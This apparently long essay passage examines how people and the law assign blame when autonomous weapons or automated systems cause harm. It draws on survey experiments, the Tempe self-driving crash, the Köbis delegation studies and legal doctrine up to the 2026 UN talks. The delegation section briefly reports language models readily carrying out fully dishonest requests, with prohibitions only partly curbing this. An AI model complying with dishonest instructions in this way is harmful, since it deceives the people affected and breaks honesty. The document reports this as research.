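If the ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.73 means that a random German who read about the robot would have about a 70 per cent chance of rating the general as more responsible than a random German who read about Woods would. With no effect, the chance would be 50 per cent.

Participants held the robot less responsible than Woods, but its average rating was still above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and close to the midpoint in Japan. Kneer and Christen had asked about causal responsibility just before, so that people would keep the two ideas apart, and the average answers did differ. Sparrow therefore seems to have been wrong about what people would say, though he may still be right that robots are not to blame.

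Participants held the general more responsible when he sent the robot. Americans and Germans clearly held him responsible only in that version, while the Japanese did so in both. The ratings for the general are the reverse of the tendency Kneer and Christen describe, to "partly exculpate" people higher in the chain of command when they work with a machine. He got less blame for sending the robot than Woods got for dropping the bomb, but that comparison is hardly fair, since Woods chose to bomb men who were surrendering and the general had ordered an attack on a factory.

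When the researchers averaged the ratings of the pilot and the general, they found no significant difference between the human and robot versions. Some responsibility seems to have moved from the pilot to the general, and little seems to have disappeared. However, with roughly 50 people per version in each country, the study could have missed a modest drop.

### People who won't judge a machine

Rating scales have a weakness here because someone who thinks it makes no sense to ask whether a robot is morally responsible still has to choose a number. Some will choose 1, but others may choose 4 because it seems noncommittal.

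*AI in the Sky* (Malle, Magar and Scheutz, 2019) reports three surveys about a military dilemma, in which respondents could say they were not comfortable judging a machine morally. A human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an artificial intelligence could launch a missile at a terrorist compound and risk killing a child, or cancel the strike and risk a terrorist attack. Only 51 per cent of respondents were comfortable making moral judgements about the autonomous drone, compared with 72 per cent for the AI.

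Respondents who were willing to judge the machines thought they should follow the same norms as the pilot. Malle and Scheutz (2021) report the same pattern in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, a summary of research on life-and-death decisions. But the difference in blame between humans and machines depended on whether the agent launched or cancelled the strike. Malle, Magar and Scheutz suggest that people less readily see a machine as part of a social structure. For instance, a pilot who launches an approved strike can say that his superiors approved it, but people may be slower to accept that justification from a drone.

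These comparisons leave out almost half of the people asked about the drone, presumably those least inclined to blame it. Kneer and Christen included such people but gave them no way to reject the question. Both studies found that many people will blame a weapon, but neither reliably measures how many.

It is also unclear what people mean when they blame an AI. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two experiments on bail decisions, each with 200 people, using real cases from Florida. An AI or a human either advised on the decision or made it. When things went wrong, participants blamed the AI about as much as the human, and were about as likely to say that it should compensate the people harmed. Since a program has no money, some of them may have had the company behind it in mind.

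The same participants were willing to blame an AI for a failure but reluctant to put it in charge of preventing one. They were much more likely to say that a human had the task of protecting a defendant's rights, or the authority to prevent further offences, than to say that an AI did.

Kneer and Christen offer two other explanations for why people blame robots. People may wrongly credit a robot with malice or recklessness, or they may talk as if it had intentions because that is the easiest way to make sense of what it does. Boots's complaint about headlines on killer drones was aimed at the second habit. Someone who talks this way might still say, if asked, that only the crew was guilty.

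### Whether blame for the machine excuses people

Blaming a drone is more harmful if it leads people to blame the commander less, and Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found some evidence in *Who's to Blame?* that it does. In their first two studies, people blamed an agent more when it had broken a norm, and this effect was the same for humans and machines. In the third, the more people blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other, whichever of them was the machine. An officer could therefore benefit from a report that emphasizes the machine's mistakes.

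In *Political Accountability and Autonomous Weapons* (2015), the political scientist James Igoe Walsh used a survey experiment to test the worry that voters might stop holding a president to account for failed missions or civilian deaths if the weapons chose their own targets. People still held political and military leaders responsible when the weapon was autonomous, and they also assigned some responsibility to its designers and programmers.

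Thomas Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl reached a less comforting result in *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022), a laboratory experiment in which people who delegated a decision escaped punishment more easily if they delegated to a machine than to another person. Kneer and Christen call this consistent with their own findings, but the two studies disagree about the effect of choosing a machine over a person, since General Smith fared worse when he chose the machine.

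The settings differed enough to explain this. General Smith sent a machine with a bomb into a war, which many people may think reckless in itself, and readers of a story can call him responsible without consequences for anyone. Neither experiment shows that machines in general protect their users from blame or expose them to it.

Results also depend on whom the researchers ask about. Kneer and Christen asked about a general and a pilot, so participants could not blame the company that built EMEX2. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, asked a representative sample of Americans about drone operators in cases where a mistake had killed civilians, and varied how much the machine did by itself. Asking about the operator is important because the operator is often the only person near the machine when it fails.

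### The moral crumple zone

The junior soldier blamed for a weapon's failure is an example of what Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls a "moral crumple zone". She argues that people tend to blame the nearest human, who may have had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it at that human's expense.

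Elish drew the idea from histories of accidents, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. In both, the operators made mistakes while automated systems were giving them confusing information. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado was in a similar position, although the inquiry did not blame them.

The usual modern example is the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. A Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car hit her as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel to take over if the software failed.

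According to the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept switching its label for her between vehicle, bicycle and something else. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to be off whenever Uber's computer was driving, and some months earlier had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

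The investigators said the probable cause was that Vasquez had been looking at her phone instead of watching the road. They also faulted Uber for assessing the risks poorly, supervising its drivers poorly, and doing too little about the complacency that sets in when people watch a machine that rarely fails. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

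Vasquez only partly fits Elish's pattern. She had a brake pedal and would probably have had time to use it, so she deserved some blame. But the distribution of blame does fit the pattern, because prosecutors charged only her, even though engineers and managers had removed the other safeguards and made her attention the last one.

An experiment suggests that ordinary people share this bias. In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues described to participants cases in which a car killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control. If only one had made an error, people blamed that one more. If both had, as in Tempe, people blamed the machine less than the human. The researchers feared that juries would therefore be too easy on faulty software.

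This is compatible with the heavier blame for General Smith. No human operator was in place to stop EMEX2, so participants who wanted to blame a human could blame only the general. Adding a junior operator to approve each strike might lower the general's share of the blame, even if the operator can do little except press the button.

How much an operator can do depends on the options the software offers. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing an AI system, warns against what it calls pseudo-choices. Participants had an option that could not resolve the situation, and they chose it in only 44 of 2,800 decisions (1.6 per cent). A soldier whose screen offers one workable action and one useless one is in much the same position. The log records the soldier's approval, but that is very little evidence of whether anyone exercised judgement.

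### What delegation does to the person who delegates

The studies so far ask bystanders to judge somebody else, but critics of autonomous weapons also worry about the weapons' effect on their users. Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, writes that critics mainly fear leaders and soldiers will no longer feel responsible for force, because they neither understand the machine's decisions nor answer for them. He thinks training could prevent much of this, and notes that drone pilots suffer post-traumatic stress at about the same rate as pilots in a cockpit. Distance alone does not seem to spare drone pilots the psychological burden, though they still choose their targets.

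The best evidence on delegation concerns dice. Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*, a set of 13 studies published in *Nature*, paid people according to the number they reported after a die roll, so a lie earned them more. When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95 per cent were honest. Others had to instruct a machine to do the reporting:

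- If they wrote explicit rules, such as "when the die shows 3, report 3", about 75 per cent stayed honest.
- If they chose the examples from which the machine would learn, about half did.
- If they only set a goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, just 12 to 16 per cent chose full honesty.

People cheated more as their instructions became vaguer. Someone who turns a dial towards profit gets the same lie as someone who writes "when the die shows 3, report 6", but without explicitly ordering it. The three methods resemble three ways of directing a weapon: a written firing rule like the Harpy's, a set of training pictures, and an instruction to destroy whatever is in an area. A commander who would never order a strike on a bus might find it easier to set a low threshold for what counts as a launcher, which could lead to the same strike.

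That is speculation, since the experiment involved only small sums of money and nobody was hurt. A commander also has legal advisers and a career to lose. But the result makes the slogan less comforting. People may well remain to blame for what their machines do, as Boots says, and still behave worse because a machine is acting for them.

In other studies, Köbis and colleagues had people give instructions in ordinary language to language models or to human agents. People did not always request more cheating from the models than from the humans, but the models were far more likely to carry out a fully dishonest request. Specific prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. Carpenter and Human Rights Watch similarly feared that robots would carry out an order to massacre civilians that soldiers might refuse.

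Adriana Salatino and colleagues tested a scenario closer to war in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025). Military cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack, given the enemies present and the risk to bystanders. They worked without advice, with an AI that favoured attacking, or with a cautious one. In the morally difficult cases, the advice swayed their decisions. The cadets also reported feeling less responsible when either AI advised them.

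The cautious AI also lowered the cadets' sense of responsibility, so the cause was apparently having an adviser at all rather than the comfort of blaming an aggressive one. An indirect measure of how much the cadets felt in control did not fall along with their reported responsibility, and it rose in the morally difficult cases. What people say about their responsibility may therefore not capture everything they feel.

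The cadets kept full control of the decision. Under the usual conditions for blame, they were as responsible with the AI as without it, provided they understood the risks equally well. Feeling less responsible did not excuse them, but it might make them less careful. *Don't blame me* adds that an overseer who thinks of an AI as a moral agent may wrongly assume that it weighed the moral considerations before making its recommendation.

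### Does the phrase "killer robots" shift blame?

Robillard worries that talk of killer robots shifts blame away from people. It could do so by making the weapon sound like a villain with its own plans.

In 2014, a reader commenting on Carpenter's Duck of Minerva post about robots and rape complained that campaigners who had chosen a name like "killer robots" could hardly object when the debate turned silly. A commenter from the campaign answered that it had chosen the name to get people's attention, and that arms makers call their products Reaper and Predator. Carpenter replied that the media had used the phrase before the campaign did. She had also tested it in a survey and found that people's reactions "don't change significantly" whether the question mentions killer robots or autonomous weapons.

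The survey, which she describes in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*, covered 1,000 Americans. About 55 per cent opposed autonomous weapons, and 53 per cent supported the campaign to ban them. If half the respondents saw each label, a difference of up to about six percentage points could have been indistinguishable from chance. So the label probably had no large effect on opposition, but it could have had a small one.

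None of this answers Robillard's worry about blame, because Carpenter measured attitudes to the weapons. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, measures principled opposition by asking, for example, whether machines should ever make life-and-death decisions without human control. Someone could strongly oppose letting machines do this and still hold the commander who allowed it wholly to blame for a strike.

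Other psychologists have tested the worry more directly. They told more than 400 people about an armed humanoid robot whose guns went off during a raid on a terrorist compound and killed a teenage girl. Participants blamed the robot more when the story described it as more sophisticated, although the girl died in the same way. In related experiments, people held a device more accountable when the researchers called it an "autonomous robot" than when they called it a "machine".

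So wording can increase how much people blame a machine, and in the third study by Meier and colleagues, blaming a machine reduced blame for the human. Together these results make Robillard's worry plausible, but they come from different stories and different participants, and in General Smith's case both the robot and its commander got substantial blame. A proper, inexpensive test would describe the same strike in two versions, call the weapon a "killer robot" in one and a "guided munition" in the other, and ask people how much the commander is to blame.

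### From whom people blame to whom they should

Himmelreich would agree with the participants who held General Smith responsible for the robot's bombing. Sparrow could reply that they were making him a scapegoat. The two disagree about what a commander deserves, but both could accept all the study's results, because it measured only what people think he deserves. In *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, a reply to Danaher, Kraaijeveld (2020) questions whether the human urge to punish is any evidence about whether punishment is right.

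Participants also might not stand by their answers if they saw both versions of the story. Kneer and Christen note that blame ratings are prone to biases, which tend to shrink when the same person judges both versions, but their participants saw only one. Someone who read about Woods and EMEX2 side by side might notice that the general gave the same order each time, and might then want a reason for blaming him more in one case. If he knew less about how the robot would behave, that would be a good reason. But it comes from the knowledge condition, and would be just as good if every participant had overlooked it.

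Surveys matter to arguments that rest on claims about people, such as Sparrow's remark that we baulk at blaming robots and Danaher's prediction that people will search for scapegoats. An army should also want to know that its operators may feel less responsible when software advises them, so that it can train them accordingly. But even if all 307 participants had blamed only EMEX2, General Smith would still have been the person who could have kept it on the ground.

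## Who answers in law

Boots's view that a machine cannot be the guilty party is already the position in law. In 2019 the states in the weapons convention adopted eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Under one of them, humans must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The draft that the CCW Group of Governmental Experts circulated in December 2025 applies the same principle to states, parties to a conflict and individuals. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, also welcomed the sentence when the experts met in March.

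An officer therefore cannot escape a charge by saying that the software did it. But the principle only rules out the software as a defendant. It does not guarantee that a court can convict anyone else or order them to pay damages. *Mind the Gap* (2015), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, argues that a court usually could not.

Suppose the drone's mistaken strike on the lorry loaded with drainage pipes killed the driver, a civilian. His family could hope for a criminal trial, a payment from the state that sent the drone, or a successful suit against the company that built it.

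### The intent that a war crime requires

A crime normally consists of a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to direct an attack intentionally against civilians. For a result such as a death, the accused must have meant to cause it or known that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. When the militia leader Thomas Lubanga appealed his conviction, the court's judges interpreted this knowledge as virtual certainty that the result would follow.

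The officer who launched the drone believed it would attack rocket launchers, so she did not commit this crime. She would be guilty if she had known that the only vehicles in the valley were civilian lorries and had sent the drone to destroy them. Human Rights Watch likewise considers a person directly responsible for what the weapon does only if they deployed it intending to commit a crime.

Criminal law usually takes one attack at a time, and before each attack the commander had good reason to expect the drone to hit a launcher. A prosecutor might argue that, having approved 5,000 attacks, she could be almost certain that at least one would hit the wrong target. But that argument would also convict anyone who approved a long bombing campaign with human pilots, since pilots make mistakes too.

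Some courts have accepted a less culpable state of mind than the Rome Statute requires. In 2003 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, over the siege of Sarajevo, and held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians. By that standard, a commander who launched an untested drone over a crowded town might be guilty, though carelessness alone would not be enough.

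Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks the intent requirement makes prosecution unlikely when a drone kills unforeseeably while nobody can observe it. That is probably right about the lorry, but his own example, the Zaporizhzhia case, supports it less well. Attacking a civilian object on purpose is a separate war crime, so prosecutors there might need to prove only that someone knowingly sent a drone to destroy a civilian petrol station, not that anyone intended the three deaths.

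### A subordinate that cannot commit a crime

If the person who launched the drone is innocent, prosecutors can look further up the hierarchy. Command responsibility makes a commander criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. In outline, prosecutors have to prove that:

1. subordinates committed a crime;
2. the commander had effective control over them;
3. the commander knew about the crime, or had reason to know;
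4. the commander failed to take necessary and reasonable steps to prevent or punish it.

The lorry case fails the first requirement of command responsibility, because a drone has no state of mind and so cannot commit a crime for its commander to prevent. Human Rights Watch concludes that command responsibility would never apply to the acts of such a weapon, and the current wording of the law makes that conclusion hard to avoid.

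The organisation then sets the first step aside and argues, less convincingly, that the others would usually fail too. It asks, for example, whether one robot's unlawful attack would put a commander on notice about every robot of the same model. It should if the robots run identical software that no longer learns. A drone that has mistaken a lorry for a launcher is strong evidence that its copies could do the same, whereas one soldier's crime is weak evidence about other soldiers. The question is harder when a weapon keeps learning in service or makes a new kind of mistake.

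Human Rights Watch also points out that a commander may be unable to stop an attack because the machine acts too fast or the radio link fails. The commander does lose the power to punish, but with fair warning can still ground every machine of that model, which prevents the attack more reliably than a radio call would.

Courts differ on how much a commander has to find out. Under the standard Human Rights Watch describes, a commander who never received information alarming enough to justify an inquiry is not liable, however negligent. The Rome Statute also covers commanders who "should have known", which could include one who never asked for the test results.

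This kind of case is hard to win even when the troops are human. In 2016 the International Criminal Court convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician, of failing to prevent or punish murder, rape and pillage by his militia in the Central African Republic. Two years later the appeal judges acquitted him, partly because the trial judges had given too little weight to the difficulties a commander faces when his troops are in another country.

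### The case that existing law is enough

Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the laws of war, answered the critics in his 2013 paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. He argued that a person still has to decide how to program the weapon, and that anyone who programs it to commit war crimes is accountable for them. So is a commander who knew or should have known about the programming and did nothing.

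Treating the programmer or operator as the subordinate who commits the crime avoids the problem of the missing subordinate. This works well when someone ordered the harm, so a ruler who sends drones to massacre a village has no better defence than one who sends soldiers. But it does not help the lorry driver's family, because nobody programmed the drone to attack lorries.

Schmitt's side can fairly reply that an honest mistake by a person is not a war crime either. In October 2015 an American gunship crew attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, having mistaken it for a building held by the Taliban, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its members but brought no criminal charges. The general in charge, Joseph Votel, explained that the term "war crimes" is typically reserved for intentional acts.

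Sparrow's example of bombing surrendering soldiers is different, because prosecutors could charge a human pilot even if his commander had no warning. If a machine did it, they would have nobody to charge. Human Rights Watch makes this comparison and adds that the machine could repeat the act until a superior was on notice. Autonomy therefore creates a new gap in criminal law for acts that a human would have committed on purpose, while the gap for mistakes such as the lorry and the hospital already existed.

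National law can narrow the accountability gap. American military law punishes dereliction of duty and killing by culpable negligence, and many other countries have similar offences. Human Rights Watch treats negligence mainly as a matter for civil suits, and so understates what criminal law covers. But enforcement depends on an army's willingness to prosecute its own officers, and the Kunduz case is not encouraging.

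Several governments share Schmitt's view. A Reuters report carried by ThePrint in March 2026 lists Russia and the United States among those who say that existing law suffices. At the UN expert group's last session that autumn, recorded in *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the British delegate argued that people exercise control through the whole system of governance around a weapon, and that it would be a mistake to focus on one moment in its life cycle. The delegate for the Red Cross, which wants a treaty, conceded that the laws of war do not necessarily demand direct control over the weapon, but said they do require people to control its effects in each attack.

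Panama's delegate gave a more practical reason for insisting on human control, which was that without it nobody could establish who was legally responsible for a war crime. This concerns evidence as much as guilt, because an army that has to record who set the target types, area and duration of a flight also gives investigators the names of those people.

### What the state owes

The family has a better claim against the state. International law treats what an army does as the act of its state, and a state that breaks its obligations must repair the damage, usually even if no one proves that any individual meant harm. Governments applied this to autonomous weapons in the *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022), agreeing that a state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits involving such weapons. Even Human Rights Watch accepts that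 lawyers could assign responsibility to the state fairly easily, though it objects that this punishes no particular offender.

State responsibility still requires a breach of international law. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. If the army never tested its recogniser on lorries, it probably broke that rule, and the state owes reparation for the driver's death. If the army tested the drone thoroughly and restricted the flight to an area with little civilian traffic, but the drone still killed him, there may be no breach, in which case the state owes nothing.

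It is harder to collect compensation from a state than to show that the state owes it. Only states can bring cases against each other at the International Court of Justice, and only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. State immunity will usually block a family from suing a foreign state in their own country's courts. The International Court upheld that rule in 2012, when it found that Italy should not have let its courts hear claims against Germany for Nazi war crimes.

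The family could also sue in the courts of the country that launched the drone. Human Rights Watch examined American law as it stood in 2015, reasoning that victims who could not win in a country so friendly to lawsuits would be unlikely to do better elsewhere. The US government allows people to sue it for negligence in many cases, but it makes exceptions for policy choices, combat and harm in a foreign country, and a drone strike abroad could fall under all three.

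In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. American courts dismissed a suit by the victims' relatives because the shooting was a combat activity. Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability. The families received money more than seven years after the deaths, and only because their government had pursued the claim.

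### Suing the manufacturer

The dead passengers' relatives also failed in their claims against the companies that made the ship's air defence system, because American courts extend the combat exception to military contractors. Human Rights Watch explains that a contractor is also immune if the government approved precise specifications for the weapon, the weapon met them, and the company did not hide a known danger. A firm that sold the army a standard product, with no real government part in the design, could lose this second defence.

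If a court did hear the lorry driver's family, they could claim that this drone was badly made, meaning that it departed from its design. A court can infer a fault when brakes fail, because sound brakes do not fail, but a civilian's death is much weaker evidence of a fault in a weapon. The laws of war allow some incidental civilian deaths, and the recogniser may have worked exactly as designed.

Plaintiffs could instead claim that the drone's design was defective. They would then need expensive experts to show that its risks outweighed its benefits, often by pointing to a safer alternative. The manufacturer could answer that the drone protects soldiers, that nothing comparable exists, or that everyone knows a weapon is dangerous. A judge might also think the army that ordered the drone is a more suitable defendant, but the army is immune.

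Human Rights Watch mentions another obstacle, which is that American courts had generally looked for manufacturing defects in tangible things, not in software. Legislators can remove this kind of obstacle quite easily. The European Union's 2024 product liability directive expressly counts software as a product. But that does little about immunity or secrecy, and a family in a war zone still has to find a lawyer in another country.

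### Liability without fault

In *War Torts* (2016), the American law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed that a state using autonomous weapons should pay for any serious violations of the laws of war they cause, whether or not anyone was at fault. A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer pays compensation. Crootof accepted that these weapons might sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, in which case nobody would be guilty under criminal law. She also thought a successful ban was unlikely. She compared the situation with the industrial revolution, when courts developed modern tort law because new machines were injuring people in new ways.

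The lorry driver's family might still lose under that version, because an honest mistake after careful testing may not count as a serious violation. In a second article, in 2022, Crootof proposed that states should also pay for civilian harm from lawful acts of war. The family would then need to prove only that the drone killed him. They would not have to reconstruct what its software computed, which is hard to do when the drone has blown itself up.

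Human Rights Watch considered a similar scheme, in which victims would file a claim with the government that used the weapon. Some countries compensate people injured by vaccines in this way, and others have suggested it for self-driving cars. The organisation doubted that many governments would agree, or that the weapons are valuable enough to society to justify the scheme. The comparison with vaccines is also weak because a government that compensates vaccine victims is paying its own voters, whereas a drone's victims are mostly foreigners, often on the enemy's side.

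A compensation fund does not require a rule about autonomous weapons. Since 2023 the Council of Europe has run a register of claims for deaths and damage caused by Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Because the invasion was unlawful, relatives do not have to prove that a particular strike broke the laws of war or show whether a pilot or a program chose the target. But the register only records claims, and someone still has to provide the money to pay them.

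Human Rights Watch's main objection is that compensation would neither deter nor condemn. The claim about deterrence seems too strong. The settlement over the Iranian airliner came to roughly $300,000 for each victim with an income. If a state had to pay that much for every wrongful strike, each killing one person, its army might be able to buy a $1 million software update that reduced the expected number of such strikes from five to one. The update would save 4 × $300,000 = $1.2 million, which is more than it cost. At $5,000 a death it would save $20,000, and an army that thought only about money would not buy it. Deterrence therefore depends on the size of the payment. It also depends on whose budget the payment comes from, because a general is unlikely to worry much about a bill that goes to the finance ministry.

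The second half of the objection is right. A parliament can require the state to pay compensation for every civilian its drones kill, but that law would not make a careful commander guilty of anything. Legal liability can settle who pays, but it does not resolve the dispute between Sparrow and his critics over who deserves blame, and some families will care more about blame than about the money.

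### Rules for weapons that nobody is watching

Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants new rules to cover more than individual intent. He argues that when a drone flies through jamming, only what people did before the launch can count towards liability. In November 2026 he proposed enforceable obligations for states that field unpredictable weapons and liability for the companies that build them.

The first would help most if the obligations were specific. If a state had to test each model against civilian vehicles, keep the results and limit how long it may search, investigators could establish a breach from the paperwork, without knowing what the drone saw. The second is only a sketch, because he does not say whether a company would be liable without fault or how far down the supply chain liability would run. A firm that sells a general-purpose computer should probably not pay on the same terms as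 one that trains a recogniser to find launchers, since only the latter can test the recogniser on lorries full of pipes.

He made the proposal days before governments met to consider the text that their experts had agreed on 4 September. Italy's mission to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) says 128 states backed that agreement. According to the chair, the agreed elements include a description of the weapons, a requirement of control and human judgement, steps to reduce risk, and measures on responsibility and accountability (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, automatic transcript). Castellanos-Jankiewicz complains that they assign no responsibility to technology companies. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations got important paragraphs deleted at the last minute. Türkiye stated for the record that, in its view, the elements create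 no new legal obligations and the word "must" only reflects duties states already have (United Nations transcript of the final day).

The review conference extended the experts' work to 2028 and gave them the task to "develop" an instrument because some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", according to the conference president's remarks in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, reports that around 100 countries favour binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel oppose the proposed approach. The month before the conference, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly. But the weapons convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a treaty there. In 2028 the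 experts are due to recommend whether their instrument should be binding, Anews reports. Campaigners have proposed turning to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, if the experts cannot agree.
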